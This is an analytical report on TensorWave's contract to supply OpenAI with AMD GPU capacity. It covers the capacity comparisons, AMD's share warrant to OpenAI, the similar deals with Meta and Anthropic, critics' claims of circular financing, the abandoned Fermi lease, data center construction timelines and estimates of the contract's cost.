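| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| CoreWeave's Texas site | 132 | 160,000 | 1,210 |

If all of TensorWave's capacity were running today at one site, that site would rank second in the world by computing power but outside the top five by electricity use. It would have almost eight times the computing power of CoreWeave's site and use three and a half times the electricity. Nearly all of the advantage in computing power per megawatt comes from newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave uses Nvidia's B200, an earlier generation. At CoreWeave's ratio of computing power to electricity, 457 megawatts would provide only about 554,000 H100-equivalents.

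Other sites will also get newer chips. Epoch AI projects that CoreWeave's site will grow to 528 megawatts and 638,000 H100-equivalents by early 2029, about half of TensorWave's computing power. But that projection keeps computing per megawatt almost the same as it is now. If CoreWeave fills its later buildings with newer chips, much of the difference will disappear.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time, and uses a factor of 1.5 for other sites. Most of these estimates start from a site's power and the efficiency of its likely chips, much like the estimate for TensorWave, so they share some of its weaknesses. Epoch AI's figures also sometimes differ between its pages. Its ranking of 6 November gives Colossus 2 an IT capacity of 946 megawatts, 300 megawatts less than the list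 used here.

H100-equivalents also overstate the MI455X's performance for some work, because they ignore memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 3.35 terabytes per second. The MI455X counts as ten H100s, but it has only 5.4 times as much memory and reads it about seven times as fast. When chips are generating answers and memory speed is the bottleneck, TensorWave's capacity would equal about 840,000 H100s instead of 1.23 million.

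Competing data centers should be much larger by early 2028. Epoch AI projects that Google's Goodnight data center will reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will reach 3.5 million a month later. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, three times TensorWave's total across all its sites. Such projections can slip, as Epoch AI had expected Meta's Prometheus to reach about a million by October 2026 but currently still lists the site at 770,000.

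Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents of computing from all suppliers, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, on 1.9 gigawatts of power. TensorWave's finished sites would provide about 70% as much computing on roughly a quarter of the power. But OpenAI's power use roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so the new sites will be a much smaller share of its total by the time they are complete.

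## AMD's financial ties to OpenAI and TensorWave

AMD may give OpenAI several billion dollars' worth of AMD shares for chips that TensorWave buys. OpenAI gained the right to those shares through a partnership it signed with AMD in October 2025, thirteen months before TensorWave announced its contract. AMD also owns a stake in TensorWave, so it has a financial interest in both parties to the contract.

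### The 6-gigawatt partnership

The partnership's 6 gigawatts will span several generations of AMD GPUs. The first gigawatt will use the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X. OpenAI (2025) announced that this deployment would begin in the second half of 2026. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expected the whole agreement to bring in "tens of billions of dollars in revenue".

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mentions a binding commitment by OpenAI for only the first of six gigawatts. The purchase agreement is private and may contain other obligations, but as far as the public record shows, OpenAI can decide later whether to buy the other five.

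Deployment of the first gigawatt is under way and roughly on schedule. AMD said in its July announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), that OpenAI expected to bring Helios racks online from the fourth quarter. Kovar reported that the first ones were running by early November. A full gigawatt would take about 4,100 racks, if the figure refers to IT capacity and each rack uses 245 kilowatts. Neither company has disclosed how many racks OpenAI has.

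AMD's revenue forecast suggests that most of OpenAI's gigawatt is still to come. Meta has its own 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD, and *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta could buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years. If that sum covers all 6 gigawatts, a gigawatt costs about $10 billion. AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter from all its products. To finish OpenAI's gigawatt by New Year, AMD would have to earn more than half of that revenue from GPUs for OpenAI. OpenAI's price may differ from Meta's, but probably not by enough to make this plausible.

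### How the warrant works

AMD has given OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. That price is nominal, but OpenAI has to meet a set of conditions to get the shares.

The warrant vests, meaning OpenAI earns it, in parts as OpenAI buys AMD chips. The first part vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, further parts vest as purchases grow, and the last requires the full 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last part.

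Once the shares vest, OpenAI can buy them only if it has also met what AMD calls "certain other technical and commercial conditions". OpenAI described these as milestones needed to deploy AMD's chips at scale, which could range from getting its software to work on them to securing enough data centers.

AMD blacked out the schedules that list these conditions and the number of shares in each part. An even split would give OpenAI about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, but AMD may have reserved more for later purchases to keep OpenAI buying.

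The warrant expires on 5 October 2030, and OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by then. It would also lose them if AMD ended the purchase agreement early for cause, such as a serious breach by OpenAI. To buy all 6 gigawatts in the four years from October 2026, OpenAI would have to average 1.5 gigawatts a year, half of the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for all customers in 2027.

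OpenAI can pay the one cent in cash or by giving up some of the shares. If it chooses the second method, the number it receives is:

Shares received = Y × (A − B) ÷ A

Y is the number of shares OpenAI has a right to buy, A is AMD's average market price over five trading days, and B is the one-cent price. At a market price of $454, OpenAI would give up about 3,500 of the 160 million shares.

OpenAI gets no voting rights or dividends until it buys the AMD shares. It can then sell them on the stock market and spend the money on anything, including more computing capacity.

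### What the warrant is worth

AMD's share price has almost tripled since the companies agreed the warrant, raising the warrant's potential value. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* gives the last closing price before the announcement. Colliander used a price of about $540 in early November 2026. The price had dropped to about $454 by 24 November, based on *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* (Scott, 2026), which valued OpenAI's and Meta's warrants at $72.6 billion each.

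| | AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement, October 2025 | $164.67 | $26.3 billion |
| Early November 2026 | about $540 | about $86 billion |
| 24 November 2026 | about $454 | $72.6 billion |
| Final price target | $600 | $96 billion |

These values apply only if OpenAI earns every share, and it is far from doing so. AMD's share price would have to rise 32% from $454 to reach the final target.

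AMD's share price may already have reached that target once. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported that the shares had recently climbed above $600. A brief rise may not be enough, because the schedules AMD blacked out may require the price to stay there for some time. But the last part can't have vested at any share price, because OpenAI hasn't bought 6 gigawatts.

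Each new share AMD issues reduces the fraction of the company that its other shareholders own. AMD has about 1.64 billion shares. If it issued all 160 million to OpenAI, OpenAI would then own about 8.9% of the company. Meta has a warrant of the same size, and Colliander calculates that the two together could own just over 16%.

AMD also recorded a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the warrants in the third quarter, equal to 66 cents a share. The charge came as AMD began shipping its MI450 chips, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). According to Colliander, AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, based mainly on its share price, and Hu expects the adjustments to grow. The charge shows that deliveries have started, but not that OpenAI has received any shares. AMD expects to give more detail in 2027 about when it will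 issue them.

AMD and OpenAI agree in the warrant to treat it for tax purposes as "a sales discount or allowance". Unusually for a discount, its size depends on AMD's share price. If the warrant's shares are divided evenly among the gigawatts, the shares for one gigawatt were worth $4.4 billion at the October 2025 price and $12.1 billion at $454 per share. If a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $10 billion, AMD could be giving OpenAI shares worth more than the chips.

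The warrant may still be a good bargain for AMD's shareholders. AMD fixed the number of shares in it when the share price was much lower, and the existing shares have since gained about $470 billion in value. If the OpenAI agreement caused even a fifth of that gain, it has more than paid for the warrant so far. Nobody can measure the agreement's contribution, because AMD has also won other large customers and sold many more server processors over the same period.

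### Whether TensorWave's chips count

TensorWave's 457 megawatts equal 7.6% of the 6 gigawatts in AMD's partnership with OpenAI and 45.7% of the first gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies says TensorWave describes the contract as roughly 8% of the partnership, but adds that the companies haven't disclosed whether the capacity counts toward the total.

According to AMD's filing, chip purchases count toward the warrant whether OpenAI makes them directly or "indirectly through third parties", which the filing calls Authorized Purchasers. A cloud company that buys GPUs and rents them to OpenAI fits that description. The binding commitment for the first gigawatt also allows indirect purchases, so AMD and OpenAI evidently expected OpenAI to use suppliers like TensorWave.

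AMD's agreement with Meta has a stricter version of this rule. Third parties must buy the chips "for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates", according to AMD's filing, as carried by Boardroom Alpha. TensorWave would probably meet even that requirement if it applied to OpenAI, because OpenAI will be the only tenant. The executive in charge of OpenAI's data centers also said that the TensorWave contract advances the partnership with AMD.

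The chips therefore probably count, but the public documents don't prove it. AMD and OpenAI may have to approve each Authorized Purchaser, and neither has said that TensorWave is one. An executive can also describe a contract as part of a partnership without meaning that it earns shares.

If the chips do count, it is still unclear how AMD measures a gigawatt. The percentages above assume IT capacity. If AMD uses facility power, TensorWave's sites would provide about 594 megawatts, or 59% of the first gigawatt. But the filing refers to gigawatts of "GPU products", which could mean only the power used by the GPUs. On that measure, about 121,000 GPUs at 2,500 watts each would come to roughly 300 megawatts, or 30%.

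If the 457 megawatts measure IT capacity and the shares are divided evenly per megawatt, TensorWave's purchases would earn OpenAI about 12.2 million shares. These would be worth $5.5 billion at $454 a share and $7.3 billion at $600. Spread over the six-year contract, the lower figure is about $920 million a year, which OpenAI could set against its rent. TensorWave would pay for the chips but OpenAI would receive the shares, so TensorWave may have asked for a higher price.

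OpenAI might not receive any shares specifically for the TensorWave chips for a long time. If OpenAI's other suppliers complete the first gigawatt before TensorWave's sites open, the TensorWave chips would count toward a later batch of shares, which has a higher share-price target.

The filing ties the first part of OpenAI's shares to the delivery of chips, whereas OpenAI's announcement ties it to their deployment. The difference could matter if TensorWave's buildings are late, because GPUs could be delivered and then sit in a warehouse. The undisclosed technical conditions may prevent OpenAI from receiving shares for unused chips.

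### AMD's agreements with Meta and Anthropic

AMD has since made agreements with two other large AI developers:

| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| AMD GPUs | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts | up to 2 gigawatts |
| Shares AMD gives | up to 160 million | up to 160 million | none announced |
| Money AMD invests | none announced | $1 billion | up to $5 billion |
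| First gigawatt | began in the second half of 2026 | first part of the warrant vests when AMD ships it | due in the first half of 2027 |

Meta's warrant is nearly identical to OpenAI's, with the same one-cent price and the same final target of $600. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD also agreed in October to invest $1 billion in a sale of new Meta shares. Nvidia had already committed $3 billion. AMD's investment is small compared with the value of the chips Meta may buy, and Meta has a large advertising business to pay for them.

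Under its agreement with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, AMD would by contrast buy shares in its customer instead of giving the customer shares in AMD. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes the $5 billion as a potential investment, so AMD may pay less. At about $10 billion a gigawatt, the full sum would cover a quarter of the cost of Anthropic's 2 gigawatts of chips.

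That makes the Anthropic agreement closer to a supplier lending its customer the money to buy its products. Anthropic could receive cash before it has paid for all its GPUs, whereas OpenAI gets no AMD shares until AMD has delivered a full gigawatt. But AMD would own a stake in Anthropic that could rise in value, while it receives only the chip orders and $1.6 million for the shares it issues to OpenAI.

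*AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X when it signed its deal with AMD. The two companies are also using Claude to speed up the development of AMD's software, according to *Anthropic to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD Instinct MI450 chips* (Evertiq, 2026). AMD's chief executive said on the company's November call that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get Anthropic's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend (Chinese transcript in 东方财富网, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026). This account comes from AMD, which sells the chips, but if moving a model to them has become that easy, AMD should need to offer customers less to make them switch.

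### Is the demand circular?

Some of the money OpenAI spends on the TensorWave deal could return to it. TensorWave will spend much of OpenAI's rent on AMD's GPUs or on repaying the loans that bought them. If those GPU purchases qualify OpenAI for AMD shares, OpenAI can sell the shares to pay more rent. AMD holds its stake in TensorWave through AMD Ventures. It also promised to cover TensorWave's obligations under the now-abandoned Fermi lease if TensorWave couldn't pay.

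Critics call such arrangements circular, because the same companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. Colliander gives two more examples from the chip industry. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in exchange for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

These deals could make demand for AMD's chips look stronger than it is. Suppose OpenAI would not choose the chips at full price but buys them because AMD's warrant gives it free shares. AMD reports the sales, investors conclude that its chips are popular, and its share price rises. The warrant is then worth more, which gives OpenAI more reason to buy the next gigawatt. AMD's sales keep growing, but they become a worse measure of demand for its chips.

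If AMD's share price fell sharply, OpenAI's AMD shares would be worth less, and missed price targets would keep more from vesting. OpenAI would then have less reason to buy AMD's chips when AMD most needed the orders. If OpenAI also had trouble paying TensorWave, AMD could lose both a customer and its investment in the company.

AMD's defenders can reasonably reject the simplest criticism, that AMD is paying for its own sales. OpenAI gets nothing from the warrant until AMD has delivered a gigawatt of chips, so someone other than AMD has to finance that first gigawatt. TensorWave and its lenders would finance any part of it at TensorWave's sites. AMD's investment in TensorWave couldn't pay for the order either. At $10 billion a gigawatt, GPUs for 457 megawatts would cost about $4.6 billion, while TensorWave's 2026 funding round raised $350 million from all its investors.

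This answer gets weaker after the first gigawatt, since OpenAI could then sell its AMD shares and use the proceeds to buy the second. Delivery also shows only that someone bought the chips, not that OpenAI needed them or kept them in use.

The other defense is that people really do use AI. OpenAI has roughly a billion users, and each request takes computing power. This is strong evidence of demand for computing, but many users pay nothing, so it doesn't show that OpenAI can afford everything it has ordered. It also doesn't show that OpenAI would choose AMD over Nvidia without the shares. Colliander cites a Reuters quote from Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, who thinks the incentives explain some of AMD's sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia matters more.

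AMD's list of early Helios customers gives O'Donnell some support, though less than it seems to. Of the five companies AMD named in November, OpenAI and Meta have warrants, and Anthropic has been promised an investment. Microsoft and Oracle appear to be buying without such incentives, but both run computers for OpenAI, so some of their orders may be meant to meet OpenAI's demand.

The best evidence would be large orders for which the customer receives only chips. If OpenAI kept buying AMD's GPUs after earning its last share, the critics would have been wrong about its motives. This may not be testable until 2030, when the warrant expires.

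The price of the TensorWave contract would help show sooner whether AMD's chips are competitive without the warrant. If OpenAI is paying no more than it would for equally capable Nvidia systems, before counting the shares, then they are. If it is paying much more, the shares are probably making up the difference. OpenAI's use of the racks would also help show this, because a company that took AMD's chips mainly for the shares would tend to run its important work on Nvidia's and leave AMD's idle more often.

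Whether OpenAI can pay the rent depends on its finances. Revenue from subscriptions and other sales reflects what its customers are willing to spend, but paying the rent by selling AMD shares would be the circular financing that critics describe. AMD's disclosures in 2027 should show when that could begin.

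## Where TensorWave will find buildings and power

TensorWave reportedly has about 35 megawatts of capacity today. It has to open thirteen times that much in about 15 months, and it hasn't named any of the sites it will use. If the "early 2028" deadline means the end of February, it has to add an average of almost 30 megawatts a month, counting from the announcement.

TensorWave will probably do most of the work near the end of the buildout. If it opened nearly all of the capacity between July 2027 and February 2028, it would install almost 50 Helios racks, or about 3,500 GPUs, a week. The largest cluster it has described publicly has 8,192 GPUs.

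The 35-megawatt figure comes from Nexithon Technologies, and it roughly fits what TensorWave has disclosed about its hardware. In June, TensorWave announced that it had 8,192 MI325X GPUs online and was preparing larger deployments of the newer MI355X in several new North American regions. An MI325X draws up to 1,000 watts. Adding 50% for processors, fans and network equipment, that cluster would need about 12 megawatts. The remaining 23 megawatts could power about 11,000 MI355X GPUs, which draw up to 1,400 watts each. That number is plausible for the new deployments, but it doesn't prove that TensorWave has finished them.

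TensorWave also plans to grow from 225 employees to more than 1,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean hiring nearly 60 people a month. Its landlords' contractors can put up the buildings, but TensorWave needs its own staff to install the racks and keep them running.

### What "secured" capacity can mean

TensorWave has claimed since June that it has secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data center capacity. That is over four times OpenAI's order, but it almost certainly doesn't mean 2 gigawatts of finished buildings. The largest data center in Epoch AI's list has an IT capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, and TensorWave, with 35 megawatts of computers, would have no reason to rent dozens of empty halls.

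"Secured" has no fixed meaning in this business. It could describe any of these arrangements:

| What TensorWave might have | What the site's owner has agreed to | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually only to negotiate | Either company can walk away |
| Option or expansion right | To let TensorWave take more space later, on agreed terms | The owner may lack the power or money to build it |
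| Signed lease with conditions | To provide a building once the conditions are met | A loan or guarantee falls through |
| Lease on a building under construction | To finish the building by a certain date | Equipment or the grid connection arrives late |
| Finished building with power | To hand over the space | The racks arrive late |

Only the last two are much help to OpenAI by early 2028. The others can become buildings too, but usually not within 15 months unless the owner has already arranged the electricity.

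The history of TensorWave's "more than 2 gigawatts" figure suggests that it covers some looser arrangements. TensorWave first used the figure in June, two months before it signed the Fermi lease for a 222-megawatt building, with rights to two more. Dina reported the same figure in November, after that lease had ended. The Fermi site may never have been part of the total, or TensorWave may have included it in June, while the two companies were still negotiating, and later replaced it with something else.

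It is also unclear whether the 2 gigawatts measure IT capacity or facility power. If they measure facility power, they would support about 1.5 gigawatts of computers, and OpenAI's order would take up 30% of the total. TensorWave therefore needs a bit less than a third of its secured capacity to be open by early 2028, and could fill the order even if the rest were never built.

### The sites TensorWave has named

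TensorWave has disclosed two small sites. In January 2026 it chose the data center company TECfusions to provide 10 megawatts near Pittsburgh and another 10 megawatts in Tucson, Arizona. The Pennsylvania site can reportedly expand to 1 gigawatt.

No source connects either site to OpenAI, and the dates suggest that TensorWave wanted them for something else. It chose the sites six months before AMD launched Helios, and in June it was preparing to install the MI355X in new regions. The two blocks may already be part of the 35 megawatts TensorWave has today. Its older cluster accounts for all but 23 of those megawatts, and the two blocks would account for 20 of the 23.

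A 10-megawatt block could hold about 37 Helios racks if other machines used a tenth of the power, and TensorWave would need about 46 such blocks for OpenAI. Schneider Electric's plans for Helios halls include a 10.4-megawatt version for new buildings and a 6.2-megawatt version for existing ones. The contract amounts to about 44 of the larger halls or 74 of the smaller.

The planned expansion to 1 gigawatt in Pennsylvania matters more than the first 10 megawatts. If the 1 gigawatt refers to facility power, the full site could support about 770 megawatts of computers, more than enough for the whole 457-megawatt OpenAI contract. But the remaining 990 megawatts may depend on substations, generators or buildings that don't exist yet, and could make up almost half of the 2 gigawatts that TensorWave has secured.

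TensorWave may well have other sites that it hasn't made public. It has reason to keep quiet while it negotiates, because a landlord who knows it has promised OpenAI capacity by a certain date can ask for more rent. Fermi, as a listed company, has disclosed much more about its site.

### The Fermi lease

Fermi's lease with TensorWave lasted about three months. Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas and US energy secretary, founded Fermi in 2025 with Toby Neugebauer, its first chief executive. The company is building Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo, in Carson County. It plans 17 gigawatts of capacity there, powered by its own gas, solar, wind and nuclear plants.

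The project was in trouble before TensorWave arrived, according to ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026). In 2025 Fermi announced a letter of intent with an unnamed tenant with a strong credit rating. The tenant later withdrew, the share price fell and investors sued. Neugebauer and the chief financial officer left in April 2026. By 14 October the shares were at $3.16, down from $25 a year earlier.

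The TensorWave lease was meant to end this run of bad news. On 13 August, with its second-quarter results, Fermi (2026) presented the lease as a "binding agreement" with its "first anchor customer", and as one of five goals it had met in about 90 days. Anna Bofa, a Fermi executive, told investors that the company had been talking to roughly a dozen possible customers and partners. In the call transcript, *Fermi Inc. Common Stock*, she said the market had "signed up for" the project, not just validated it in concept.

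The 15-year lease was for a 222-megawatt building due in the second half of 2027, and TensorWave could expand into two more phases. Three phases of that size would come to 666 megawatts, consistent with the companies' stated total of more than 650.

ServerNews, relaying a report by Datacenter Dynamics, says TensorWave agreed to 650 megawatts, with 222 as the first part. But TensorWave's lawyers, Foley & Lardner, describe a lease for the first phase and only "expansion rights" for the rest, so about two thirds of the 650 megawatts was an option. ServerNews also calls the 222 megawatts IT capacity, whereas the lawyers and Fermi call it facility power. The lawyers are more likely to be right because they worked on the lease. Counting the 222 megawatts as facility power leaves 51 megawatts less for computers, or about 15,000 fewer MI455X GPUs.

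The "binding" lease also still had to close, which required the companies to meet certain conditions by a set date. One of those conditions evidently involved a guarantee. On 22 September, Fermi (2026) announced that the two companies had moved the closing date to 31 October "as guaranty discussions continue".

Fermi needed a guarantee because it had to borrow money for the building, and its lenders would depend on TensorWave's rent to be repaid. TensorWave had promised about $6.5 billion, but its investors had valued the whole company at only $1.55 billion in June, so a lender would want to know who would pay if TensorWave couldn't.

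In October, AMD agreed to provide credit support for the first phase, which means it promised to cover another company's obligations if that company can't pay. AMD also signed a framework for expanding the site to 650 megawatts.

It is less clear whose obligations AMD would have covered. ServerNews writes that AMD would in effect guarantee Fermi's obligations, which would help Fermi raise money for construction. But a landlord's lenders usually want a guarantee of the tenant's rent, and the September talks between Fermi and TensorWave fit that arrangement better. A rent guarantee could have exposed AMD to more risk, because it could have lasted for years and covered a large part of the $6.5 billion, while a construction guarantee might have expired once the building was finished.

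In mid-November, around the time of the results call scheduled for the 12th (Fermi, 2026), press reports said that the lease had ended despite this support and that Amazon was the new customer. TensorWave announced its contract with OpenAI on November 16.

Fermi may not have a firm replacement. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a review of AI equipment loans from 5 December, describes the campus's only tenant document as a non-binding letter of intent. This is presumably the arrangement with Amazon, though the review doesn't name the tenant when discussing the campus. The review puts the effective interest on Fermi's loans for turbines and other equipment at 12.3 to 16.9%, which suggests lenders still consider the campus risky.

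It is unclear why the lease ended. Fermi may have preferred Amazon, which needs no guarantor and could fill much more of the campus. But it would be odd for a company in Fermi's position to give up a binding lease supported by AMD for a letter that either side can abandon, unless the lease was already failing. The companies may not have met the lease's conditions by the 31 October deadline, since the reports came less than two weeks later. Or TensorWave may have wanted to leave because it had found better sites.

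The building couldn't have provided OpenAI's first capacity, because TensorWave expects that in the first half of 2027 and Fermi planned to deliver the building in the second half. No available source connects the Fermi site to OpenAI, but it could have served a later part of the contract. Three phases would have supported about 512 megawatts of computers, and OpenAI has ordered 457, though the similarity in size may be a coincidence.

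The loss of the lease is therefore evidence about the 2 gigawatts, not evidence that the OpenAI contract is behind schedule. TensorWave didn't get a building even though it had a signed lease, a landlord with land and permits, and a promise of support from AMD.

### From land to running racks

A developer has to complete several steps, some of which can overlap, before a site can run its first program. The ranges below are rough estimates for large American sites in 2026, and individual projects can fall well outside them.

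| Step | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Grid connection, with spare capacity nearby | 1 to 3 years |
| Grid connection that needs new lines or power plants | 4 years or more |
| On-site gas generation, with the machines already on order | 1 to 2 years |
| Local and environmental permits | 3 to 12 months |
| Construction of a new building | 12 to 24 months |
| Conversion of an existing building | 6 to 12 months |
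| Delivery of cooling and electrical equipment | 6 to 18 months, longer for large transformers |
| Installation of racks in one hall | 1 to 2 months |
| Testing | 1 to 3 months |

Getting electricity usually takes longest. Before a utility connects a large site, it studies whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, and if they can't, someone has to pay for new ones and wait for them. TensorWave's sites will need about 594 megawatts of facility power, roughly what half a million average American homes use. Spreading this over several sites helps, because a utility can more easily supply 60 megawatts in one place than 600.

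Many other companies want the same power. A US Department of Energy report, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, found that data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12% by 2028. PJM runs the grid in the Pittsburgh area and much of the eastern United States. In December 2025, it bought supply for the year starting in June 2027, which covers most of TensorWave's construction schedule, and fell about 6,600 megawatts short of its reliability target. PJM's utilities can still connect new data centers, but the shortfall gives them a reason to delay large ones or ask them to switch to their own generators when supplies are tight.

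A developer can avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. This was Fermi's main selling point, and Bofa told investors that customers wanted reliable power on "accelerated time lines". But manufacturers of large gas turbines have waiting lists of several years, so this is quick only for developers that already have turbines or can use smaller engines. They also need a gas pipeline, an air-quality permit and spare generators in case of breakdowns.

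Permitting times are less predictable than the typical wait suggests. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, also cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Most of them will never go to a planning meeting, but a small organized group can delay a project for months with appeals and lawsuits. TensorWave can largely avoid this risk by using buildings already permitted as data centers.

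Construction goes faster when a building already exists. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 after 122 days of work. It used an empty factory and ran gas turbines until the grid could supply enough power. This is an extreme case that few companies have repeated.

The liquid cooling has to be ready before the racks arrive. A hall with 37 racks would circulate about 14,000 liters of coolant a minute through them. Engineers flush the pipes beforehand to remove metal shavings and dirt that could block the narrow channels in the cold plates. Rushing this step may damage racks that cost millions of dollars each.

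Engineers first test the site with large electric heaters in place of the computers, cutting the power and switching off pumps to check that the backups work. After the racks arrive, they run heavy calculations for days to find faulty GPUs and cables. If 1% of the GPUs had a fault, TensorWave would have to find and replace about 1,200 over the whole contract. TensorWave's technicians will also still be learning about Helios's faults, because the system is new.

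### What could delay delivery

These durations leave little slack before the first deadline. To have a hall running by the end of June 2027, TensorWave would need a building with power and cooling by the end of April, even if installation and testing took only a month each. The fastest typical conversion would have had to start by October 2026, and the fastest new building by April 2026. Work on the first site therefore probably began before TensorWave announced the contract, or else TensorWave is counting on a hall that is already nearly ready.

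Such halls are hard to get, and Uko reported that OpenAI was also looking for small sites in September. TensorWave may therefore be competing with its own customer for its first building. If OpenAI could not find enough of these sites, that could be one reason it turned to a company that claimed to have some.

The power for the first phase should already be in place, so the most likely causes of delay are the cooling work and AMD's rack deliveries. A small first phase makes both easier, since a 10-megawatt hall needs fewer than 40 racks.

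Electricity is the greater risk for the rest. To finish by the end of February 2028, TensorWave would have to start even the fastest new buildings by the end of December 2026, with the land, permits and power already arranged. A utility asked for power now could meet that date only if it had spare capacity nearby. Conversions can start as late as mid-2027, but 457 megawatts is a lot to find in existing buildings.

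Using several sites limits the damage from any one delay, but makes it less likely that everything will be finished on time. Suppose TensorWave has five sites of equal capacity, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready on time. On average, 80% of the capacity would be ready on time, but the chance of all five sites being ready would be only 33%. In practice, the delays would be linked, because every site needs racks from AMD and its manufacturers. A shortage of racks would delay all five sites, while a late substation would delay only one, and OpenAI could still start using the other four.

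## What the capacity costs and who finances it

OpenAI will probably pay TensorWave between $27 billion and $55 billion over the six years. TensorWave will need roughly $8 billion of equipment to fulfill the contract, and it raised $450 million in its last two funding rounds. Neither company has disclosed the contract's value, so the payment and equipment figures are estimates based on the prices of similar projects.

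### The equipment

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of CoreWeave's Texas site at $5.0 billion for 132 megawatts of IT capacity, or $37.9 million per megawatt. At that rate, 457 megawatts would cost $17.3 billion. Epoch AI's estimate appears to cover buildings as well as computers. A new AI data center costs very roughly $12 million per megawatt without computers, so about $5.5 billion of the $17.3 billion would go on buildings and $11.8 billion on equipment.

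That is probably too high for TensorWave, because CoreWeave's site uses Nvidia chips, which generally cost more than AMD's. At the roughly $10 billion a gigawatt implied by Meta's agreement with AMD, GPUs for 457 megawatts would cost $4.6 billion. GamesBeat, reporting comments by the analyst Ian Cutress in October 2025, put the hardware in OpenAI's own 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD at roughly $96 billion, which would be $7.3 billion for 457 megawatts. That figure was part of a loose comparison with the value of OpenAI's warrant, not a cost estimate.

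TensorWave also has to buy storage, ordinary servers and the network between racks, and pay the manufacturers that assemble the racks. Adding a fifth for these costs, which is a guess, gives a total of $5.5 billion to $8.8 billion. With the Nvidia-based estimate of $11.8 billion as an upper limit, $8 billion is a reasonable middle estimate. That is about $4.8 million for each of the 1,680 racks in the central case, or $66,000 per GPU.

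### Buildings and electricity

The abandoned Fermi lease is the best guide to what TensorWave pays for buildings. The rent was $6.5 billion over 15 years for 222 megawatts, or $1.95 million a year per megawatt of facility power. At that rate, the 594 megawatts that the OpenAI sites will need would cost $1.16 billion a year, or $7.0 billion over six years.

TensorWave may have to pay more than that. Fermi badly needed a tenant, and a landlord with a powered hall ready in early 2027 can ask for a higher rent.

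Landlords usually charge separately for electricity. The bill would be about $255 million a year if the sites drew 70% of their capacity on average, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, and power cost 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and insurance might add $200 million a year.

| | Estimated cost over six years |
|---|---|
| Equipment | $8.0 billion |
| Building rent | $7.0 billion |
| Electricity | $1.5 billion |
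| Interest on loans, at 10% | $1.4 billion |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $19.1 billion |

The total is based on the equipment being worth nothing after six years. If it still has value then, TensorWave could accept a little less than $19 billion without losing money.

### What OpenAI might pay

In November 2025, IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now rents out GPUs, announced that Microsoft would pay it $9.7 billion over about five years for Nvidia GPUs on 200 megawatts of IT capacity. That is about $9.7 million per megawatt a year. OpenAI's $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave is less useful for comparison because CoreWeave did not disclose how many megawatts it covers.

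CoreWeave's targets for the end of 2026 suggest a similar price. The company expects annual revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion on more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*. That is about $11 million per megawatt a year, averaged over old and new chips and all its customers.

New contracts seem to cost far more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), citing CoreWeave's November results call, reported in *CoreWeave* that the company charges $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year on four- and five-year contracts, and more than $40 million on shorter ones.

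| Basis | Per megawatt a year | 457 megawatts for six years |
|---|---|---|
| TensorWave's estimated costs | $7.0 million | $19 billion |
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | $9.7 million | $27 billion |
| CoreWeave's average at the end of 2026 | about $11 million | about $30 billion |
| CoreWeave's four- and five-year contracts | $20–25 million | $55–69 billion |

Newer chips, which provide more computing per megawatt, explain part of the gap between CoreWeave's average price and its price on new contracts. Measured by peak speed, TensorWave's sites will provide about 2.2 times as much computing per megawatt as CoreWeave's Texas site. At CoreWeave's average price per unit of computing, OpenAI would pay TensorWave about $24 million per megawatt, close to what CoreWeave charges on new contracts.

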